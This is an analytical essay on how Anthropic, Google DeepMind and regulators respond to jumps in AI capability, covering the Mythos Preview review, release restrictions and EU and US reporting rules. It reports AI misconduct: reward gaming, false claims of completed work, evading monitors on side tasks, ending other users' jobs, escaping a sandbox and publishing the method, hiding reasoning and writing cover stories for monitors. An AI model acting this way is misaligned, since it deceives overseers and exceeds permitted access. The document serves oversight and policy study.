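In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that a new model was dangerous, so it gave the model stronger safeguards, as its written policy required. Eleven months later, it withheld another model from the general public after a jump in hacking ability, although the policy did not require this. Google DeepMind has also had several warning scores, and has mostly responded by working on safeguards while releasing the models.

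### Safeguards for a model that might not need them

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3, a set of measures that make a model harder to misuse or steal. Earlier models had protection against opportunistic thieves, and Level 3 also aims to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government.

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model needed these protections. Its policy required them anyway unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold, in this case the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers often become unable to rule out a danger well before they could prove it exists, so this kind of rule takes effect earlier than one that requires proof.

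Anthropic also began introducing the measures early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that its newest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but the company expected coming models to get closer to the threshold. The work began because of this informal forecast, and a formal trigger then determined when it had to be ready. Without the forecast, Anthropic might have had to hold back a finished model while it built the safeguards.

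### The first signs of Mythos Preview

Anthropic noticed during training that Claude Mythos Preview was unusual. The *System Card* (2026) mentions "early indications" that the model would have very strong general capabilities. These indications must have come before February 24, 2026, when staff got access.

The training run also produced a warning about the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. It also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In February Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, changed the training environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the habit appeared. Three days is little training to lose to remove such a habit, but Anthropic could do so only because it was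 reviewing the model's output during training.

After seeing signs of strong capabilities, Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it as a coding agent. Anthropic had previously let staff use a model as soon as it looked ready in tests during training. It added the review because many employees run coding agents with access to company systems, so a misbehaving model could do damage from the first day.

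During that day, only a small group could use the model. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen kinds of checks at once. The team replayed a week of staff requests to coding agents, tried to get the model to steal its own weights, and looked for signs that the model was hiding dangerous abilities. Research leaders reviewed the findings before they allowed wider use.

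This is one of the clearest cases of an informal signal of capability starting a safety process. IST, a security think tank, describes the review as an important and overlooked detail in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

### What the review missed

Mythos Preview passed. The team found no evidence that it had consistent misaligned goals, and it refused to steal its weights even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor detecting it, and it sometimes claimed to have done work that it hadn't.

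The worst problems became apparent later, when many more people were using the model. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. One employee asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended similar jobs belonging to everyone else. In a test, a simulated user told it to escape from a sealed computer and contact the researcher in charge. It did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

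Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it gave them to staff. It blames the short review, which encouraged testers to look for blatant failures, and the difficulty of simulating very long sessions. Because access was limited, the model was also used for fewer kinds of work.

Some of the behaviour was also too rare to find in a day. The model tried to hide its rule-breaking in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. If the rate had been exactly one in 100,000, the number of interactions $n$ needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case would follow from

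$$1-(1-10^{-5})^n = 0.95, \qquad n \approx 300{,}000$$

A small group of people couldn't get through that many in a day, though an automated replay might.

Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with practice runs and more realistic tests. But its plan for auditing models still leaves a large gap. Anthropic writes that its Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use of a model before an audit is complete.

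### Was the jump evidence of faster AI research?

Anthropic's internal capability index showed a clear break in trend at Mythos Preview, but the company's policy didn't require extra safeguards in response. The relevant threshold was whether AI was doubling the pace of progress, so Anthropic looked for the cause of the jump and concluded that it was human research.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the main advances, who said that earlier Claude models had not helped them significantly. The company gave some outside reviewers more detail than it published. It also pointed out that the index is backward-looking. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, but Anthropic needed to know what the new one would do.

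Staff made some large claims about Mythos Preview in its first weeks. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases the model carried out a human's plan very reliably, and the result looked like the model's own discovery.

Anthropic repeated its staff survey with 18 people. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it at least an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. None of the 16 people surveyed about Opus 4.6 had thought so. Anthropic suspected that clarifying conversations would lower the new numbers, as they had with Opus 4.6, but it didn't hold any this time, which may explain part of the increase.

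In a separate survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated in April that staff would need to be about 40 times as productive for overall progress to double. If METR is right that progress had roughly doubled by October, when employees estimated their speed-up at about 12-fold, the 40-fold figure was much too high, and Anthropic would have missed the threshold by relying on it.

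Anthropic could no longer use its automated research tasks to rule out a dangerous level of capability, because Mythos Preview exceeded the best human results on all of them. The Responsible Scaling Officer talked to employees, watched their work, and thought the model was not close to replacing them. Anthropic based its decision mainly on this view, and was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

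### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Hacking tests led to the restricted release of Mythos Preview. The model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and developed many of them into working attacks. Outside testers reported that it was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed a simulation of industrial control systems and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox.

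The gain was clearer in attacking known flaws than in finding new ones. Opus 4.6 had turned Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a similar test, which left out some of the browser's usual defences. Almost all its successes used the same two flaws, but it still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those flaws. The improvement was smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a rough description. Mythos Preview scored 83%, up from 67% for Opus 4.6.

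AI models were already getting better at finding flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that AI systems were credited with single- or double-digit numbers of new flaws through most of 2025, but Opus 4.6 found more than 500. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

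The public evidence supports a jump in one very important part of hacking: the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. A list of 500 flaws helps a company fix its software, but an attacker also needs to exploit at least one of them.

Anthropic announced on April 7 that it would not make the model generally available. A footnote in the model's system card states that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. The policy covered known and new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned models, and automated research. It did not cover hacking, so a jump in hacking ability could not meet any of its thresholds. The restriction, the strongest Anthropic has placed on a finished model, was therefore a voluntary response to test results.

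Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it to fix software before attackers had anything similar. These were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored for misuse but did not automatically block suspicious requests, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers.

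If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, other companies' models would have caught up by about November. OpenAI designated Astra Critical for hacking on September 1, less than five months after Glasswing began, so the head start was probably shorter. The Next Web reports that on June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block high-risk requests. A restriction by one company can give defenders a few months, which may not help much with software that takes years to replace.

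### Did Anthropic publish its risk analysis on time?

Anthropic's policy required it to publish an analysis of how Mythos Preview changed its assessment of risk, which it did on April 7 in the system card and a separate report on misalignment. That report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admits errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and says the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

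The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic's risk analysis of the model was late. Anthropic's policy called for one when the company publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic treated the April 7 release as meeting that condition, although only selected organisations had access. But it had announced that many of its partners had been using the model "for several weeks" by then.

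If giving the model to about 50 organisations was a public deployment, it is hard to see why giving it to a smaller group of very large companies was not. The policy did not define the term, so Anthropic could argue that only the wider release counted. A definition that included any use outside the company would remove the doubt.

The post reaches a less certain conclusion about the 30-day rule for riskier internal models. April 7 would fall within the deadline only if Anthropic had decided on March 8 or later, at least 12 days after internal use began, that the rule applied to Mythos Preview. It may never have decided that, since it considered the overall risk very low, and the policy set no date by which it had to decide.

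Anthropic has since publicly disclosed models that it does not plan to sell. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two that the company disclosed in August. One was broadly similar to Mythos 5. The other was somewhat more capable and a noticeable improvement for internal work, but Anthropic did not consider it as large a jump as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic planned to use that model only internally, so without a product launch or this disclosure, outsiders would probably not have known about it.

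### Security after Mythos

Anthropic also changed its security because of the model's abilities, but only after staff had been using it for about six weeks. In early April the security team concluded that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and employees were running far more autonomous agents than before.

Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers out of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each group had to meet strict conditions before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

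This was a costly response to a rise in capability. Anthropic disclosed it on August 31, nearly five months after it began. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered these transfers together with measures that Anthropic took after several security incidents in July, but most of the transfers came before those measures.

In April Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because of quality problems rather than a jump in any model's ability. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and had accidentally trained on some models' written reasoning. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using and removed those environments until staff had fixed them.

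None of this stopped Claude models from getting into real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on July 30, after OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach prompted it to check its own records. An outside company had left internet access open in the test environment. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after tests, so it had missed incidents already in its files.

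Anthropic then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it stopped training because models had misbehaved, although both companies already knew that those models were very good at hacking.

### A delay before the model existed

In November 2026 Anthropic took a safety step at a much earlier stage, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement. He describes the delay as a proactive decision to meet a higher standard and says that no incident prompted it.

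If security is ready when pretraining begins, thieves will never find a poorly protected copy of the new model. With Mythos Preview, much of the security work came after the model was in use. The delay also shows that a company can act on what it expects a model to be before it can test the model.

Amodei had explained part of the motive in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first of the essay's two reasons for slowing down was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Companies rarely slow down because of an informal signal like this. But the essay argued for slowing the whole industry, and Amodei does not tie the delay to a particular measurement, so nobody can say what result would have led Anthropic to start on time or wait longer.

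Concern inside the company may also have played a part. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* and reported that recent breakthroughs at both companies had shocked researchers. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned the pretraining delay in reply. The article appeared on November 24, six days before Amodei gave the details.

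Along with the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The transfer may slow Anthropic more than the delay itself. Researchers could use the six weeks to improve their methods in small trial runs before the full run begins in January, but they have less time for that if they have moved to other work.

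Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also just gone public, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and its new shareholders might well have preferred an earlier start.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January. Anthropic itself will judge whether they have. Its decision would be more convincing if it published the standard it wants to meet, as it apparently had for the engineers who could not return to product work until they finished their security tasks.

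### Would the biology tests catch a jump?

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one if it can help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

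The tests of Mythos Preview show why that doubt is reasonable. Experts found the model very good at combining published research, even across several fields. But its judgement was weaker, as it made plans too complicated and was poor at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones. No participant who used it produced a plan to cause a catastrophe that was free of critical flaws, while experts could produce largely feasible plans.

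This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was below the higher threshold, but it gives little idea of how far below. If a model has most of the necessary knowledge and mainly lacks judgement, an improvement in judgement could make that knowledge useful all at once, with nothing unusual in its earlier scores on knowledge tests. Expert trials also take so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview and used quicker tests to check that the final version was similar.

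The wording of the threshold is also a problem. Anthropic concedes that, on a very literal reading of it, Mythos Preview and many other models already give expert teams "significant help", because they make people more productive in general. It interprets the threshold as requiring help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said in April that it would probably revise the text. This stricter reading makes sense, since nearly any useful model would otherwise count, but Anthropic was deciding what the threshold meant at the same time as it was deciding whether a particular model had crossed it.

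### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

At least four Gemini models reached one of DeepMind's alert thresholds between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the company's model cards and safety reports.

| Model | Released | Area of the alert | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Hacking | Faster work on safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Extra safeguards as a precaution |
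| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Hacking | Further assessment, which found it below the critical level |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Hacking | Further assessment, with the same result |

DeepMind thought that a revised version of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the critical level within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards, as a lab should after an early warning. Almost a year later, however, it judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below that level.

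Gemini 2.5 Pro reached DeepMind's alert threshold for hacking. An early alert is better than a late one, but after this one, DeepMind could learn little from another alert about whether the next model was slightly or much better. The company would need a second, higher alert threshold, or a limit on how much a score can rise between models, for its rules to cover a later jump.

The public heard about the first alert late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a short model card 22 days later. Fuller safety results came more than a month after the release. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a safety pledge it had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google had labelled the first release experimental and replied that it was keeping its commitments. But people could already use the model, and the label did not change its capabilities. The results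 for the three later models came out with the release or soon afterwards.

### How the two companies compare

Anthropic has acted earlier than DeepMind, as far as the public record shows. It reviewed Mythos Preview before wide internal use and delayed another model before pretraining. DeepMind's documented responses came after test scores on models that it had already released or was about to release. DeepMind had less reason to hold these models back, since it judged that none had reached a critical level.

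The record for internal use is much more one-sided. Anthropic has published the date staff first got Mythos Preview, the checks it ran beforehand and the incidents that followed. DeepMind's model cards accompany releases, so they describe what a model can do at launch but not how long employees had been using it or what went wrong in that time. Anthropic has published more incidents, but that could easily be because it reports more, not because its models behave worse.

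## What must governments be told, and can staff report what they see?

OpenAI voluntarily warned the White House about Astra's hacking ability. Some laws require developers to tell governments about a model before its release, and in the European Union (EU) the first such duty can apply before training starts. But that duty concerns how much computing power the company will use, so a regulator may learn that a large model is coming but not that staff expect it to be unusually capable. Employees who want to report that expectation have legal protection only in fairly narrow circumstances.

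### Europe's early notice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the models are advanced enough to do harm on a very large scale. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of knowing that it will.

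A company can know this very early. The lawmakers' reasoning, given on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, is that large training runs take considerable planning and companies allocate the computing power in advance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can then start talking to a company before training ends.

The notice contains little information. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), it must include an estimate of training compute, accurate to within 30%, and the method used to produce it. A company that considers its model harmless despite its size can submit benchmark results or scaling laws as evidence. But the notice doesn't have to include such forecasts when they suggest a capability jump.

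The threshold is also too low to single out a surprising model. GPT-4 probably passed it in 2022, so today the Commission mostly learns from a notice that a company is training another large model. Failed experiments and research-only runs don't count towards the total, so the small trials in which a lab discovers a much better method can stay private.

Reinforcement learning does count, but it may not lead to a second notice. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the guidelines treat everything a company does after the start of the large pretraining run as development of the same model. A company that turns an existing base model into a far stronger reasoning model may therefore already have sent the only notice that Article 52 requires.

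The EU's Code of Practice partly fills this gap. It is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Signatories must assess risks throughout development, with quick tests at trigger points they define themselves, such as amounts of training compute or stages of development. The companies' first safety policies did something similar with effective compute. But the Code doesn't require signatories to send in the result of each quick test, and the AI Office normally gets a full Model Report only by the time of release.

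According to Delaney and colleagues, that report must explain how the company has used the model, including any use in building or checking other models. It must also justify accepting the remaining risk. Companies must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that nobody has released?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, the exclusion would let a company train a model for months and use it internally without any obligation to the Commission.

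The Commission rejects that reading. It holds that the duties to assess and reduce risk run from the start of the large pretraining run until the model's retirement (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The two-week notice supports the Commission's case. Lawmakers expected companies to send it before training ended, when every model is still in development. If the exemption covered all models in development, the early notice would apply to almost nothing.

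Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation built around ideas such as placing something on the market. That makes the exemption most useful to a company that never intends to sell a model. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first test of how the EU enforces its AI rules. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) reported that the Commission was looking into both companies because their agents had hacked outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

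Bloomberg reported on December 4, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The report names only OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test.

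Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk even if they happened during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such incidents, since both companies were testing their models at the time. OpenAI's position looks weaker because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach, was already on sale. It is less clear whether the Act covers the other, an unreleased research model.

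The Commission has already applied its broad reading once. Soares reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code. If the Commission is right that the Act required a report, OpenAI failed to meet a legal duty about two months before the Hugging Face breach.

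The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Restricting market access has little effect on a model the company wasn't selling. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has shut down a model, as OpenAI has said of the research model, and moved to another.

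### What American law requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers a company once it has started training a model on which it has used, or intends to use, more than $10^{26}$ operations, but doesn't require it to report the training run. Most of the law's duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. If only staff use the model, the main duty is to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. The public can't request these summaries.

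The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to help make a weapon, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A model that doubles the speed of AI research does not by itself meet this definition.

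Like the EU, California counts raw operations and makes no adjustment for better methods. Suppose a lab finds a method five times as efficient and trains a model with $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The result matches a model that would have needed

$$5 \times 8 \times 10^{25} = 4 \times 10^{26}$$

operations with the old method, but it stays below California's threshold. The total does include reinforcement learning, so the law is better suited to reasoning models than a rule based only on pretraining would be.

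SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their own safety framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fines are small compared with the EU's, which can reach 3% of annual turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover.

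A large developer has to publish its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new model. "Deploy" means giving a third party access, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. This definition might have mattered for Claude Mythos Preview, assuming the model was above the compute threshold. Giving Anthropic's early partners access was not deployment if they were mainly testing the model, but it probably was if they were using it to fix their own software. In that case, Anthropic would have had to publish its risk assessments several weeks before April 7.

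Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the Hugging Face breach might not meet any of the four definitions of a critical safety incident. Three require injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but not if this happens in an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour.

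Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said the agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter the record of their reasoning. OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, not their ability to deceive the company, so the exclusion may not apply. Still, a reporting rule should not leave this much doubt about whether it covers one of the best-known AI incidents so far.

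New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues, including the summaries of risks from internal use. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The federal government once went further. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report current and planned training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter, covering training planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule.

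The White House now relies on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.) Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These dates apply whether or not a company expects a jump. Standards still to come may determine whether an auditor would hear about a surprising training run.

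### A proposal for reports on internal use

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let companies decide what to put in their summaries. In April 2026 Delaney and colleagues proposed a common standard that would also satisfy the EU's Code. A company would first check whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released. The system might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out.

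The company would then check whether its existing argument that the system is safe still holds. Delaney and colleagues divide that argument into means (could the model do serious harm?), motive (would it try?) and opportunity (could it do so undetected?). If the risk from any of these has risen since the last report, the company should send the regulator an update within 14 days. Otherwise a quarterly report is enough. The update should be more thorough after "a major capability jump" than after a routine change.

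The evidence on means includes benchmarks and several signs that staff would notice in their daily work:

- the share of software tasks in the company's own codebase that the model can solve
- how much less compute the company needs each year to reach the same performance
- how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people
- spending on AI models for research compared with researchers' salaries
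- staff surveys of how much AI speeds up their work, with attention to the wording, the choice of respondents and the time spent on each question

The reports would also cover tests of whether a model misbehaves when it appears to be unmonitored, records of real misbehaviour, and what the model has permission to do. Details of how a company guards against its own employees would go in a confidential annex, since those details could help a thief.

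This is the best available design for turning informal signals into something a regulator can use. The survey requirements would address most of METR's complaints about Anthropic's staff surveys. The list also goes beyond test scores, which matters if Alan Chan, another GovAI researcher, is right. According to Gioino, Chan told reporters that models inside labs haven't necessarily had much safety testing, and that published evaluations may not represent how companies use them.

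The proposal could have led to an earlier report on Mythos Preview. Staff got the model on February 24, 2026, so a report within 14 days would have been due on March 10, four weeks before the public announcement. Under California's three-month schedule, a company that had sent its last summary on February 23 could have waited until May 23.

Under the proposal, reporting still starts only with internal use, and training loss is not among the indicators of means. A lab that saw an extraordinary loss curve during training would not have to mention it until staff began using the model. The company also decides whether the risk has risen, so a regulator would need people who could challenge that judgement.

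### One model, from plan to release

Suppose a large company approves a training run on January 11, 2027, and allocates the computing power that day. Training lasts from February 1 to June 30 and uses $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, at a steady rate of $2 \times 10^{24}$ a day. Staff start using the model on July 1, and the company releases it in Europe and the United States on October 15.

The run passes the EU threshold after 5 days and California's after 50. The table shows when each rule first requires the company to tell anyone outside it about this model, assuming nothing goes wrong.

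| Rule | First deadline | What the company has to say |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | January 25, or February 19 if the clock starts only when training passes the threshold | Estimated training compute |
| US federal rule as proposed in 2024, never completed | April 15 | Planned training and security measures |
| Proposal by Delaney and colleagues, not law | July 15 | Updated argument that internal use is safe |
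| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | By September 30, on a quarterly schedule | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| EU Code of Practice | October 15 | Model Report |
| SB 53, public report | October 15 | Summary of risk assessments and their results |
| White House Accord | No date tied to the model | Auditors and internal controls for the company as a whole |

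The Commission could therefore know about the model almost nine months before its release, but would know little beyond its size. American states might first learn about risk in late September, two weeks before the public. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, so the list may not reveal an unreleased model.

If early tests in April showed a large jump in hacking ability, none of the deadlines in the table would change. The company would have to follow its own framework, which might require more tests or stronger security, but its next scheduled contact with a government could still be in September.

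### Who is protected when they speak up?

Employees can disclose what a scheduled report leaves out. Most leading developers have an internal channel for raising concerns, and OpenAI published its policy on doing so in 2024. Earlier that year, Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped those terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares. The episode is a good reason not to rely only on a company's own policies to protect staff who raise concerns.

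California now requires large developers to have an internal channel where staff can report concerns anonymously. The company must update the person who raised the concern every month. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that a report accusing one of them isn't shared with that person. OpenAI's directors might have learned about the unapproved GPT-4 test in India through such reports.

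SB 53 also bars companies from retaliating against covered employees who report a concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. No such law protected the researchers who reportedly wrote to OpenAI's board about Q* in 2023.

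The protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not an engineer who watches training loss or a researcher who finds that a new model can do their job. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer and the researcher if they report a violation of the law.

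Covered employees are also protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. An evaluator who sees managers ignore a test showing expert-level help with a biological weapon would probably qualify. Someone who has seen a loss curve fall well below the forecast probably would not, because the curve doesn't show any specific danger. The protection also doesn't cover reports to journalists or foreign regulators.

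In the EU, people working with model providers can report possible violations securely and confidentially through the AI Office's Whistleblower Tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since August 2, EU whistleblower law has also covered breaches of the AI Act. This may do little to help an employee in San Francisco whose American employer retaliates.

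US federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic is now a listed company, and in November it told investors that it had met its AI research threshold. The law would protect an employee who reported that statement with good reason to think it misleading, but not one who thought it was true and reported it because it was frightening.

### What employees told Axios

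Some people at both companies went to the press. Mills reported for Axios that many employees doubt the strongest models can be released safely. The article's sources also described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

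Some insiders think the problem can be fixed. But several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

The article doesn't specify a number for "many" employees, and two dozen sources are a small and probably unrepresentative group at companies with thousands of staff. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter. But public evidence supports part of the account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI has acknowledged that an unreleased model drove the Hugging Face breach.

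OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to Mills, and neither disputed the central claim. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Anthropic was responding to the idea, under debate at both companies, of keeping future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders might then get only products built with those models. This would reduce the risk of misuse by customers, but it would also remove the release that triggers the most detailed reports. If the company in the example never released its model, the two reports due on October 15 might never be required. California and New York would still receive confidential summaries, and how much more the Commission could demand would depend on how the courts interpret the research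 exemption.

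## Should a warning sign trigger action automatically?

Companies are free to choose how they respond to most early signs of a capability jump. Since September 2026, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed stricter rules for themselves and their rivals, but they disagree about what to measure. Pachocki, at OpenAI, would start from training loss, while Anthropic would rather measure what finished models can do. Some outside researchers would limit computing power instead. Others think no single indicator is good enough to trigger action automatically, and want people to weigh several together.

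### Limits agreed in advance

In the essay that published OpenAI's loss figures, Pachocki argues that companies should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. In Kaplan's summary, each lab could adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki later told MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

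Most frontier safety frameworks are built on if-then commitments, in which a company promises that if a measure of risk reaches a certain level, it will have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. Stelling and colleagues recommend also setting a measurable standard for the safeguards and pausing development if they fall short of it. This way, the company decides what to do before it has an impressive new model to sell, and outsiders can see if it later lowers a written standard.

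Loss suits this kind of rule because a lab can forecast it from small runs. The lab would know before a big run whether the model was likely to cross the limit, and could plan a smaller run instead of stopping the big one halfway.

Loss also matters for monitoring. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. A limit on loss would therefore hold back one cause of this problem, which companies need time to solve.

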